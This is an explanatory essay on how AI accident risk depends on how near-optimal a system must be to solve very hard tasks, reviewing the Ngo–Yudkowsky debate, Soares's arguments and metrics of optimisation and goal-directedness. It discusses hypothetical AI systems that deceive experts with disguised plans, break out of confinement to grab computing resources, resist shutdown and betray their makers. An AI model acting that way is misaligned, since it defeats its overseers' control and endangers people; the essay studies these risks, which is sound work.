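# How AI accident risk depends on how close to optimal an AI must be to solve the hardest problems

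## The question and the argument it belongs to

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), accident risk is the risk that an AI system does harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. One argument for expecting severe accidents starts from the very hard problems that people want AI to solve. According to this argument, only a system that searches through many possible actions and picks those with the best predicted results can solve such problems, and a system that can search that well will behave like an agent with aims of its own. If those aims differ even slightly from what people intended, a powerful enough agent will do great damage in pursuing them.

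The strength of this argument depends on how far a system can fall short of an ideal optimiser and still solve the hardest problems. People on either side rarely state how far that is. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated a similar question in September 2021, in typed conversations that MIRI later published.

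### One request, two accidents

The reader comments under the transcript include an example of the risk. People ask an AI only for a plan to build nanomachines (molecular-scale machines), and will decide for themselves whether to carry it out. Even if nobody else has an AI of similar power, two accidents are possible.

The plan the AI prints may be a trap that looks like a design for nanomachines but brings about something else when people follow it. Reading the plan carefully first helps only if the readers can tell a genuine design from a disguised one. People can sometimes check what they could not have invented, as a mathematician checks a colleague's proof, but they may not be able to check a design for unfamiliar machinery.

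The other accident happens before any plan exists, so inspecting the finished plan would not prevent it. The AI breaks out of the computer system that confines it while its operators believe it is working on chemistry. A system with a purely intellectual job could have a reason to do this if the design needs new insights, because it then has to manage its own research. It chooses which article to reread, notices that it understands boron chemistry poorly, and goes off to learn more. These steps are harmless as long as they stay inside the system, but taking over extra computers to understand boron chemistry faster is a step towards the same goal. The commenter knew of no way to make a powerful agent that would reliably keep to the internal steps.

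Another reader objected that a different failure was more typical, in which the AI delivers exactly what the request described, but the request left out something people cared about. That is also an accident by the definition above. The commenter agreed that there were other cases besides these two.

Misuse, such as asking an AI for nanomachines to kill people and receiving a plan that works, is a separate risk from accidents. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) places the fundamental danger in misuse, because artificial superintelligence would confer great power and lower the barriers to dangerous technology, whether or not any system escapes control. He adds that many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. If Nielsen is right, much of the danger would remain even if the accident argument were completely refuted. Reducing accident risk can even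 increase misuse risk, because an AI that faithfully does what its user intends is less likely to cause accidents but more useful to someone who wants to kill people.

### Search, agency and pivotal acts

In the Ngo and Yudkowsky transcript, Yudkowsky describes search as looking for an input, such as a move or a plan, whose result scores highly. If *x* is the input, *R* is the function that turns it into a result, and *S* is the function that scores the result, then search looks for an *x* that makes *S(R(x))* high. For a chess program, *x* is a move, *R(x)* is the position the program expects to follow, and *S* is its estimate of the chance of winning from there. An optimal system finds the highest score that its information and options allow. A real system's shortfall is how far below that score it lands.

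Optimisation is a wider notion that covers any process that makes outcomes ranking high on some measure much more likely than they would be by chance. Natural selection, for example, optimises organisms for leaving descendants, though it involves no planning in advance.

Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals over time and adjusts its actions as circumstances change. Ngo roughly defined it as having large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. A chess program has some agency within a game and none outside it. Running a company takes a great deal of agency. According to Ngo, it requires long-term memory, motivation, reflection on one's own thinking, and coherent behaviour over years. The participants also use "consequentialism" to mean choosing actions or plans for their predicted results, not the ethical theory.

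Yudkowsky expected that very few groups would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a general ability to learn and reason like a human's, for the first three months to two years in the best case. After that, too many groups would have a system that would destroy the world when someone turned up its power. He used the term "pivotal act" for a task large enough to end this danger, carried out in time by one of the first groups. His usual example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt the world's specialised AI chips. He offered it only to indicate the scale of the task, and stressed that he did not plan to do it.

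### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Someone must carry out some very hard task.
2. Only strong search over actions and their outcomes can accomplish it.
3. The first systems capable of that search will be agent-like.
4. Agent-like systems with slightly wrong aims cause severe accidents.
5. Therefore accident risk rises with the difficulty of the task.

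Yudkowsky's hard task is the pivotal act. He thinks unaided people can't perform one, since otherwise they could do it now. Ngo objected that talk of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default", though he agreed to work within that framing for the conversation. The argument doesn't need that framing, because a firm that wants an AI to cure cancer or beat every competitor has also set a very hard task, and the remaining premises apply whether or not the world needs saving. Yudkowsky remarked that profitable tasks looked much more troublesome to him than proving theorems.

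The word "first" in premise 3 matters. Ngo once summarised Yudkowsky as holding that an AI able to solve these tasks would *need* a general and flexible search. Yudkowsky replied that very little is necessary across all possible designs, and that his claim was about what the first AGI people become able to build is liable to look like. The same caution applies to "only" in premise 2. Describing a safe design that could exist in principle therefore doesn't refute the argument. A critic has to show that developers could find and build that design before an easier, more dangerous one solves the same tasks.

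Yudkowsky's standard is far below perfection, though Premise 4 can sound as if it tolerates no flaw in an AI's aims. In *AGI Ruin*, a later essay, he writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks practically all of the difficulty is in reducing the risk from near-certain catastrophe to that level, and that getting it below 5 per cent would take only slightly more effort.

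Premises 2 to 4 each leave an amount unstated: how strong the search must be, how agent-like that strength makes the system, and how much harm an agent of that quality can do. If a system far below optimal can accomplish the task, premises 3 and 4 both weaken. Premise 3 weakens because a modest search can keep to one subject or stop after a few steps, and a system that works this way needs few of the habits of an agent. Premise 4 weakens because an agent that pursues a wrong aim badly makes mistakes that people notice and loses contests that a better optimiser would win. Both of the nanomachine accidents take skill, since the disguised plan has to fool experts and the breakout has to defeat whoever guards the system. If only near-optimal search can accomplish the task, developers who want it done cannot use a less capable system instead.

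However, whether falling short of optimal makes an AI safer depends on which abilities fall short. An AI that is excellent at designing molecules is safer if it is poor at deceiving people, but one that models the physical world well is more dangerous if it is bad at working out what its operators meant. Calling an AI "far from optimal" is therefore not very informative without specifying what is being measured.

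Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether agency comes in small amounts. Ngo's premise was that a system can have a little or a lot of the ability to reason about affecting the world in pursuit of goals, and that the difference might come down to training data. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the underlying facilities. Asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine, he said, is not much different from asking them for a vast number, because nearly all of the difficulty is in being able to make one. If agency is similar, a shortfall in it makes a system little safer, because the system either lacks the facility and fails at the task, or has it and is dangerous. The argument would then have to conclude that risk jumps at some level of difficulty instead of climbing steadily, and it would give no reason to worry below that level.

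### The dialogues of September 2021

Ngo and Yudkowsky talked on 5 and 8 September 2021 in chat channels that MIRI had set up for the purpose. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, moderated. Ngo wrote summaries between and after the sessions. Yudkowsky corrected them line by line, and Soares added notes. Jaan Tallinn, a funder of AI safety research, also commented. Others, including Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Rohin Shah, joined later conversations in the series.

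The published version opens with Yudkowsky asking readers not to report anything as his "main idea" or "key point", because what he argues in a given conversation depends on where the other person is stuck. He would rather they write that he gave a certain reply to a certain question. Soares made a related remark about consequentialism, which takes up much of the transcript. He said that Yudkowsky sees it as closer to an obvious background fact, and that the conversation stayed on it because people in their circle disagreed. The five steps above are therefore a reconstruction of one thread in the exchange, and Yudkowsky has other reasons for expecting disaster that don't depend on them.

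Soares twice tried to name the crux, the question the disagreement depended on. During the first session, he suggested it was whether systems capable of a pivotal act would by default use their outputs to steer the future, if no significant work had gone into alignment (making an AI pursue what its developers or users intend). Ngo accepted that as a crux for one candidate act, producing better alignment research, and perhaps for some others, but not for all.

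In notes dated 12 September, Soares tried again, comparing effective plans to lasers, whose light waves travel in step. A plan that forces history into a narrow outcome has parts that work together in this way, while the parts of a plan from a language model of that time would interfere with each other. Soares guessed that Ngo might accept this and still deny that saving the world requires laser-like plans. He thought they disagreed mainly about how far people can get with the clumsier kind of plan, and less about which acts would be pivotal. Soares did not expect AI that had memorised huge numbers of shallow patterns to be enough to either save or destroy the world. He expected a phase change before the serious dangers began, but admitted that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had already surprised him by how far shallow patterns could go.

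Soares's version of the crux is how far short of optimal an AI can fall and still solve the hardest problems. Both sides can accept that an ideal planner would be dangerous and still disagree about whether anyone needs to build something close to one.

### How agentic is the first AI that can do the task?

Ngo later gave the question its most usable form in the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In it, Wentworth considers a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He says that most of the promising plans involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring resources are hostile to human values, so the danger is already present in the search for a plan.

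Ngo replied by substituting other tasks for curing cancer: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture in number theory), founding a billion-dollar company, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy. The reasoning has the same structure for each task, but it plainly fails for chess, where programs beat grandmasters without harming anyone. Ngo thought that it very likely failed for the poem too, and probably for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede that it held for taking over the galaxy, and asked why it should also hold for curing cancer.

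One reader answered that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a company are both hard, but only founding a company requires much contact with the real world. Ngo found this sensible except for where the reader drew the line between safe and dangerous tasks. He asked why danger should not begin with tasks half as hard, twice as hard, or ten times as hard.

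Others pointed out that an arbitrarily powerful optimiser would be unsafe even if its task were only to win at chess, since it might armour its servers against being switched off or drug the opposing grandmaster. Ngo did not dispute this, but he was asking how agentic the *first* AI that can do task X will be, for a range of tasks X. He hoped that for some pivotal X the answer would be "not very". He argued that a highly agentic AI misbehaving on task X is poor evidence on this question, because such an AI would misbehave on almost any task. This is a strong point, because many vivid examples of dangerous optimisation describe systems far more capable than their task requires, and so don't show how capable a system needs to be to do the task.

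Ngo's reason for hope was comparative advantage. Evolution selected humans strongly for pursuing goals among rivals and hardly at all for abstract research, so they took over the planet before settling the Riemann hypothesis. Training could do the reverse and produce AI that does groundbreaking science but remains much worse, relative to humans, at anything like seizing power. Ngo expected this reasoning to fail eventually, once systems become so general that they could easily take over the world even though it is not their strength. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether it still holds for the first systems able to do a pivotal task. Yudkowsky thinks it doesn't, because intelligence and agency are too closely linked.

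In the first dialogue, Yudkowsky was asked how far above human level a question-answering system could go before it decided to take over. His rough answer was that an AGI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more concerned about one at Einstein's level. Ngo thought it suspicious that the limit of what safe systems can do should fall right between most people and Einstein.

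A reader who sided with Yudkowsky on the cancer question conceded that nobody knows the exact threshold, but put it at the point where a system realises it could score higher by betraying its makers. The reader added that such a system might still be too weak to win. The range of useful systems between that realisation and the ability to act on it may be wide or almost empty, and the accident risk from the first AI able to do a pivotal task depends heavily on how wide it is.

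## Ways to measure how far a system falls short of optimal

Anyone estimating how wide that range is must first choose how to measure the shortfall. The measure could be how strongly a system selects among plans, how close its score is to the best possible, how consistently it pursues a goal, or how much of its ability it uses. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another, or do well on all four but only in one narrow field for a few minutes. Selection strength matters most for premise 2 of the accident argument, consistency for premise 3, and breadth and duration for premise 4.

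### Selection strength in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed measuring the strength of optimisation in bits. The calculation needs a ranking of outcomes and a way to measure the size of any set of outcomes, which can be simple counting if the list is finite. If *f* is the fraction of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached, the system's optimisation power is −log₂ *f* bits, so each extra bit means *f* is half as large.

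Suppose an AI chooses among 1,024 plans, all equally likely to come up by chance and no two equally good. Picking the best one means hitting a target of one in 1,024, which is 10 bits. Picking at random from the top sixteenth, the best 64 plans, guarantees at least 4 bits, so this method may fall as much as 6 bits short of optimal. A system built to choose in roughly this way is called a quantilizer.

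Real systems rarely have a complete list of plans. Developers often have a model produce *n* plans, score them all and keep the best. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is one way to measure how far this moves the output from what the model would ordinarily produce. It is the average logarithm of the factor by which selection changes each plan's probability, with plans weighted by how often selection picks them.

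The answer for best-of-*n* sampling follows in a few steps. Let *u* be the share of the model's ordinary plans that score below a given plan. For an ordinary plan, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* plans, it has the probability density *n·uⁿ⁻¹*, which piles up near 1. If there are no ties, averaging the logarithm of that density gives

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

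in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. For *n* = 1,024 this is about 5.9 nats, or 8.6 bits. It is less than 10 bits because 1,024 random draws can miss the top 1,024th of the model's plans, and do so about 37 per cent of the time. Doubling *n* adds only about one bit, so each further bit takes as many new samples as all the earlier ones put together.

The number of bits also depends on the baseline, so a claim that some task takes 30 bits means little without one. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several proposals, assumes a default distribution as its baseline, which can represent what would happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action. Any grammatical sentence reflects a huge amount of selection compared with random strings of letters, but almost none compared with the sentences people ordinarily write.

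Bits also don't reflect how a system found its result. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader noted that a program can play provably correct checkers, so if a mechanical solution involved no optimisation, playing checkers would require none. The reader concluded that impressiveness must be more complex than optimisation power. Leaving out the process is a serious gap for the accident argument, because premise 3 is about the process that finds a plan, and two very different processes can find the same rare plan.

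### Regret

Bits measure only how outcomes rank, not how much better one is than another. Suppose the top 64 of the 1,024 plans would each cure between 90 and 91 per cent of patients. A system that picks among them at random can fall 6 bits short, but its cure rate will be at most one percentage point below the best plan's. But if the best plan cures everyone and the second-best cures nobody, a system that picks the second-best fails completely despite being only one bit short.

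Regret measures this loss directly, as the average score of an optimal policy minus the average score of the system. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The two medical examples also show that premise 2 depends on how steeply scores drop just below the best plans. A hard task requires near-optimal search only if that drop is steep. If thousands of different plans would do nearly as well as the best, a much weaker search is enough, even when those plans are a tiny fraction of the total.

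Calculating regret requires knowing the optimum, which is possible in small artificial worlds. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language model with optimal policies for reaching a goal on a two-dimensional grid. The model performed worse on harder grids, but its performance held up when the researchers altered the grid without making it harder. They also used probes, which decode information from a model's internal activity, and found that the model had a coarse map of where it and the goal were. Its moves broadly fitted that map. An agent can therefore have high regret because its map is inaccurate, even when it is pursuing the goal sensibly.

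For harder tasks, people can only guess at the optimum. One commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* thought the best possible chess player was probably not much stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program, because people have put so much effort into the game, but nobody has a comparable estimate for founding a company.

The optimum also depends on which options are considered. A chess program may have almost no regret when the options are limited to legal moves. If they also include drugging the opponent, the same program falls well short of the best available chance of winning, and an AI that reduced its regret by drugging the opponent would be causing an accident. Low regret is therefore reassuring only when all the options considered are harmless.

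### Goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse scores +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

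To measure how goal-directed the mouse is, they take every average score it could achieve and find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This gives a family of predictions that assume nothing about the mouse except how well it does. They then pick the prediction that fits its actual behaviour best, and subtract how well a purely random guess would fit. In symbols, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is

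MEG = max over *q* of the average of Σ [ln *q*(action | situation) − ln(1/*k*)]

where *q* is one of the predictions, *k* is the number of actions available, and the sum runs over all the decisions. For the mouse, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50 and a random guess has −0.69, so its MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69.

The two measures give different results for the same mouse. Its average score is 0.6, which is 60 per cent of the way from a random mouse's score of 0 to an optimal mouse's score of 1, but its MEG is only about 28 per cent of the optimal mouse's.

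MacDermott and colleagues note that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese has the worst possible regret, but its MEG is 0.69, the same as the optimal mouse's. They suggest that anyone who dislikes this result could make the score negative for behaviour that does worse than chance. The unsigned version is useful for assessing accident risk, because a system that reliably works against what people want is not harmless, even though it scores terribly on how well it does what they want. MacDermott and colleagues also extend MEG to cases where nobody knows the goal, by searching over a class of possible goals. One such case is a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences.

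MEG doesn't distinguish a mouse that can't find the cheese from one that doesn't bother. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing a system with the best it could do given its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose a mouse chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time in a task where guessing would give 50 per cent. If it has poor eyesight and 80 per cent is the best it can manage, it scores 1. If it sees well enough to get every choice right, it scores 0.6.

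Everitt and colleagues tested language models in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error of around a tenth of the block's height. There were four main tasks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them.
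- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** work out the two towers and build them, while each action has a 20 per cent chance of changing to a random one and each status update has a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- **Combined task:** do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

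The researchers also tested each component skill separately, such as estimating one block's height or building a specified pair of towers. They then used these results to simulate how well a model would do on the full task if it performed every component as well as it had in isolation.

The study tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times on each task and number of blocks. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall somewhat short on information gathering and the combined task, though the gap was too small to be certain. Models often took too few measurements. Most could estimate a height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

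These results are weak evidence about current systems. The models are old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's responses. The method also assumes that models perform as well as they can on the component tests. A model that underperformed on those tests too would look less capable, and therefore more goal-directed, than it is.

The distinction still matters for premise 4. According to Everitt and colleagues, an AI would have to be excessively goal-directed to use unethical or unsafe means to a longer-term goal, and many ethical principles require people to be only partly goal-directed. For example, making money is good, but not by fraud. A system that falls short of optimal because it refuses to commit fraud is much safer than one that falls short because it is bad at fraud, since the latter becomes more dangerous as its abilities improve.

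### Breadth and duration

A system could do well on all these measures in one task and pursue no goal outside that task. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue, distinguishes a system that works towards one fixed goal in every context from one that can pursue goals capably but whose goals depend on the context. Breadth measures the range of contexts in which a system pursues the same goal, and duration measures how long it keeps adjusting its actions to reach that goal.

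The duration of a system's goals matters because the usual argument about slightly wrong goals assumes long-term planning, as *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* points out. Goal duration differs from the ability to finish long tasks, which the research organisation METR measures as a time horizon, because a system might finish a long task by pursuing a series of short-lived goals.

People's goals often change as they work. One reader of *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* observed that someone who decides to clean the kitchen for five minutes acts much like a single-minded optimiser during that time. Someone looking for a new job, however, may want something different by the time they find one. The reader thought that the goals of AI trained by trial and error might also change with experience, and that this could make the AI easier to correct, but admitted that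 the human case is not strong evidence. The goals could also change for the worse. Still, changing goals undermine the assumption that a system good at long tasks must hold one goal throughout.

### Whether selection strength marks a danger line

Wentworth's argument about curing cancer relies on good plans being extremely rare. Another reader asked why it mattered whether they were 1 per cent of all plans or one in ten billion. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of selection in the first case and about 33 in the second, and the reader saw no clear difference in kind between the two. Anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can train a model to imitate their judgements, and then train an AI to produce plans that the model rates highly.

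A second reader replied that judging plans takes too long. If it takes ten hours to think through the consequences of one plan, finding a good one among a hundred takes about 1,000 hours. The reader estimated 100,000 years for the rarer case of one good plan in ten billion, but that figure is for a hundred million plans. Ten billion would take about 11 million years.

The first reader answered that people can compare plans long before any of them is good. For example, researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people say which of two attempts looked more like one, starting before any attempt had succeeded. The reader also thought that 33 bits was far too optimistic for real plans, and gave a 50% chance that the number needed was between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. But they thought it unlikely that developers could reach 100 bits and then meet a fundamental obstacle.

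The second reader remained unconvinced, because recognising a solution doesn't always help in finding one. Building a self-driving car that never crashes is hard, even though crashes are easy to recognise. A Go program that loses 99.999 per cent of its games to an expert program may lose for a structural reason, and an AI that keeps proposing dangerous plans may also do so for a structural reason.

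A third objection was about mistakes in judging plans. Suppose a harmful plan passes inspection one time in a million. If there are 100 harmful plans for every good one, about 10,000 good plans pass for each harmful one. But if there are 10⁵⁰ harmful plans for every good one, 10⁴⁴ harmful plans pass for each good one. The first reader replied that people can double-check and combine several sources of information, but the objector pointed out that the checks aren't independent. The objector seems right about the disguised nanomachine design, which could fool every expert for the same reason.

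None of this shows that a system becomes dangerous at a particular number of bits. A chess program that finds the one good move among 32 legal ones applies 5 bits of selection. If every position is like that, its total passes 33 bits on the seventh move, though the program is harmless. Another reader of the thread proposed using unlimited computing power to simulate every arrangement of 100 atoms and find the smallest working logic gate. This selection is also very strong, but the simulation contains only the atoms, so a design would not rank higher for being able to manipulate people.

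The kind of output the AI is asked for matters more. Another reader compared two ways of asking for a cancer cure. If the output is a chemical mixture to inject into patients, a mixture containing nanobots that seize power might technically work, but it would be far more complicated than an ordinary drug. If the output is a program running on a server, the program has to acquire a lot of power before it can treat anyone, and acquiring more is a small further step.

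The number of bits affects how developers can get a good plan. They can get 7 bits by generating a few hundred plans and reading them. They can't get 33 bits that way if each plan takes hours to judge, so they have to train a system that aims at good plans from the start. Premise 3 then depends on what kind of system that training produces.

The table compares four systems on these measures. The entries are rough judgements, except for the result on language models' use of their abilities. The chess engine is probably much closer to optimal than the company founder, but a founder with bad aims could do far more harm.

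| System | Selection strength | Regret | Goal-directedness | Breadth and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Up to about 5 bits a move, compared with random legal moves | Probably small, if only legal moves count | High during a game | One game |
| Theorem prover that only searches for formal proofs | Very high, compared with random strings of symbols | None when it finds a proof, if all valid proofs count equally; otherwise often unknown | High during a search | One subject, for one search |
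| Company founder | Probably high, but there is no agreed baseline | Unknown, because nobody knows the best possible result | Often high, but goals shift | Many areas of life, for years |
| Language model | Low for ordinary replies, compared with human text; higher after best-of-*n* sampling or training for results | Varies by task; measurable in small artificial worlds | Most models tested in spring 2025 used their abilities only partly | Very broad abilities; goals depend largely on the context and may last only as long as the task |

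## Why hard tasks might require agent-like search

Much of the case for premises 2 and 3, that the hardest tasks need strong search and that the first systems capable of it will be agent-like, rests on what it takes to keep a project directed at its goal for years while the world changes. A company founder has to do this and a theorem prover does not, though both may select very strongly among options.

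### Correcting errors on long tasks

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, all of which must succeed, and a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, it finishes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. Now suppose the system detects nine in ten of its failed steps and retries each of those until it succeeds. Only one step in 1,000 then stays wrong, and the chance of finishing rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Checking and retrying make the system more than 8,000 times as likely to finish, even though it is no better at doing a step the first time.

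Over 10,000 steps, the same system's chance of success falls back below 0.005 per cent, and it has to notice 99 in 100 failures to return to 37 per cent. Training AI for long tasks will therefore select for the ability to notice and repair errors, whether or not developers intend it.

A system can repair some errors without being agent-like. A program that retries a failed download needs no goal beyond getting the file, because the step has its own test of success and retrying is the right response. A founder whose supplier goes bankrupt can't retry the purchase. She has to find another supplier, redesign the product or drop it, and the right choice depends on what the company is trying to achieve. The more often a task goes wrong in ways that retrying can't fix, the more the system has to use the final goal to decide what to do next.

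In notes on the first dialogues between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares made a similar point about plans themselves. He imagined a plan for a technology start-up that brings wealth and acclaim to almost anyone who follows it, whatever obstacles arise. To work so reliably, the plan must contain course-correcting mechanisms, such as instructions for spotting new competitors, analysing their psychology and putting pressure on their weak points. Soares finds such a plan frightening even if nothing agent-like wrote it, because the same mechanisms could keep it on course for a target that nobody wanted.

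Switching an AI off or giving it a new goal also disrupts its plan. Soares illustrated this by extending his comparison between effective plans and lasers. In his analogy, a plan that reaches a distant target is like a laser that refocuses in fog and redirects its beam around mirrors. Shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goal is like putting up a mirror, so people are asking for a plan that corrects for every disturbance except theirs. Yudkowsky liked the analogy and added that a roomful of people at a workshop had spent several days proposing systems that would let their operators shut them down, and that every proposal had failed.

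That report of failed attempts doesn't prove that every attempt must fail. The arithmetic above doesn't show that a system would treat a shutdown as a failure, since a programmer who lists the errors to repair can leave shutdowns off the list. Soares's worry applies to systems that learn what to repair from training, where nobody writes such a list.

### Why not work everything out in advance?

A system that already stored the right response to every situation would not need to search as it acted. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two players of noughts and crosses. One searches through the possible continuations before each move, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically, but if the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first player still plays optimally while the second loses to almost anyone.

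A table is practical for noughts and crosses because the game has only a few thousand positions. Soares explained in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* why a table isn't practical for something like biological research. A full plan would have to specify the next experiment for every possible result of the last one. With ten possible results each time, a series of 20 experiments has 10²⁰ branches. Many results would also call for new concepts, so the planner would have to work out theories in advance for findings that never occur. A far more compact plan is to give the job to something that reasons about the results as they arrive.

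Yudkowsky had made the same point to Ngo about rules of conduct. He said that a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer because even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour in a complicated world. An effective rule book, he argued, would therefore need a vast number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that".

These are good reasons to accept premise 2 for tasks that involve many surprises, but they don't apply equally to every hard task. Soares himself thought it plausible that people could cure cancer through an enormous amount of fast trial and error, without a plan that required reasoning in real time, though he knew of no pivotal act that looked so easy.

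### Does finishing long tasks mean wanting something?

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares moved from plans to the systems that carry them out. He was responding to people who asked when those who predicted agent-like AI would admit that language models didn't seem to want much. Soares said that the models' lack of wants and their poor performance on long tasks were "more-or-less the same fact".

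Soares meant wanting "in the behaviorist sense", in which an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is happening inside it. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to describe it as having a goal. Soares treated wanting as a matter of degree, and argued that an AI that switched targets at every obstacle would rarely reach its original one.

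He also claimed, while admitting that he gave even less argument for it, that the AI need not want what its developers trained it to achieve. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. An AI might likewise acquire a mix of goals that merely correlated with success in training. By the time anyone noticed, it would be very good at overcoming obstacles, including attempts to shut it down.

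Replying to Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system may be good at answering "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. It may answer the same question about Y equally well. Such a system adapts to obstacles and could finish long tasks, but its user can change what it pursues by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk rely on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants, so Christiano thought the post used a weak definition of wanting to support a conclusion that needs a strong one.

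Someone answered by quoting Soares's comment that it is impossible to write out a full plan for a chaotic world. Christiano saw no reason why people couldn't ask the system again whenever something changed. This deals with the size of the plan, but it is slower and less convenient. Soares replied to such designs in his notes on the 2021 dialogues, arguing that a loop in which people and an AI keep replanning together also has to steer towards an outcome, to the extent that it works.

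Soares's defenders could also say that an AI which wants whatever its prompt specifies still wants something, and that whether people can control its wants is a separate question. This is a fair defence of his title, but it doesn't establish premise 4 of the accident argument, which is about aims that are wrong and that people can't simply replace. On the earlier measures, Soares has a good case that long tasks require high goal-directedness while they last, but a much weaker case that the same goal must persist from one task to the next.

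Other readers questioned which part of an AI system has the goals. One argued that a language model may have no worrying goals by itself, while a larger system that repeatedly prompts it for the next step towards some target does have one. This reader expected harder tasks to push developers towards giving the larger system more and more responsibility for removing obstacles. If so, a dangerous optimiser could emerge without anyone training a model that has goals of its own. Another reader compared such systems to corporations, which pursue long-term goals that the parts doing the work may not share. This reader thought the danger depends a great deal on how far into the future the goals themselves extend.

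Chess shows the difference between wanting something strongly and wanting it in the face of many kinds of obstacle. Soares counted a chess program's ability to win against any defence as a limited form of wanting. A critic pointed out that the program does nothing if its opponent turns over the board, swaps the pieces or refuses to make its moves for it. The critic argued that if this counts as wanting, knowing that an AI wants something doesn't help us predict how it will behave in the real world, and if it doesn't count, an AI can plan far ahead without wanting anything. Soares can reply that wanting comes in degrees and that a chess program overcomes only the obstacles on the board. But then the risk depends on how many kinds of obstacle an AI learns to overcome, and it may learn very few from a long task in a closed setting.

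In a further reply, the reader suggested that many human desires come and go like businesses in a well-functioning economy. A business that makes apple pies forms when pies are profitable and dissolves when they are not, and nothing in the economy works to keep it going forever. Somebody answered that the pie-maker's deeper goals, such as money, status and providing for a family, do persist, and that the pie-maker acts to protect them. Both descriptions seem accurate for people, which is another reason not to rely on the human case.

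One reader later reviewed the post and judged its main point correct but familiar: people who complain that AI can't yet run a company and people who are relieved that it doesn't pursue long-term goals are describing the same thing. The reviewer listed three ways to avoid disaster anyway. First, the AI might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other goals when they conflict. Second, developers might shape what the AI wants so that betraying people never looks attractive in unfamiliar situations. Third, they might choose not to build AI that pursues long-term goals on its own, and keep people involved instead. The reviewer saw plenty of difficulties with each, and the third faces economic pressure from people who want the work done without supervision.

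There is little evidence on the supposed correlation. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie good performance on long tasks. In its preliminary results, scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software problems. Three other simple tests had correlations above 0.8. This fits Soares's view that adapting to obstacles helps with long tasks, but AI models that do well on one test often do well on others, so the correlations may partly reflect general ability. The tests also may not measure whether a goal outlasts the task.

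One of Soares's critics asked for predictions that could separate the two views. The critic's own was a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that won at least half of blind comparisons with a novel picked at random from an American bookshop. Another reader replied that the two sides disagreed about whether such an AI would still be as tool-like as GPT-4, and that nobody had said how to measure this. Good novels alone would not show which side was right, since both expected AI to get better at long tasks.

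### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky's other main reason for expecting agent-like systems was that different skills overlap. He told Ngo that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but isn't close to one that drives blue cars well. Developers could try to make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but they couldn't make it unable to drive them just by training it only on red ones, because nearly everything it learned would carry over.

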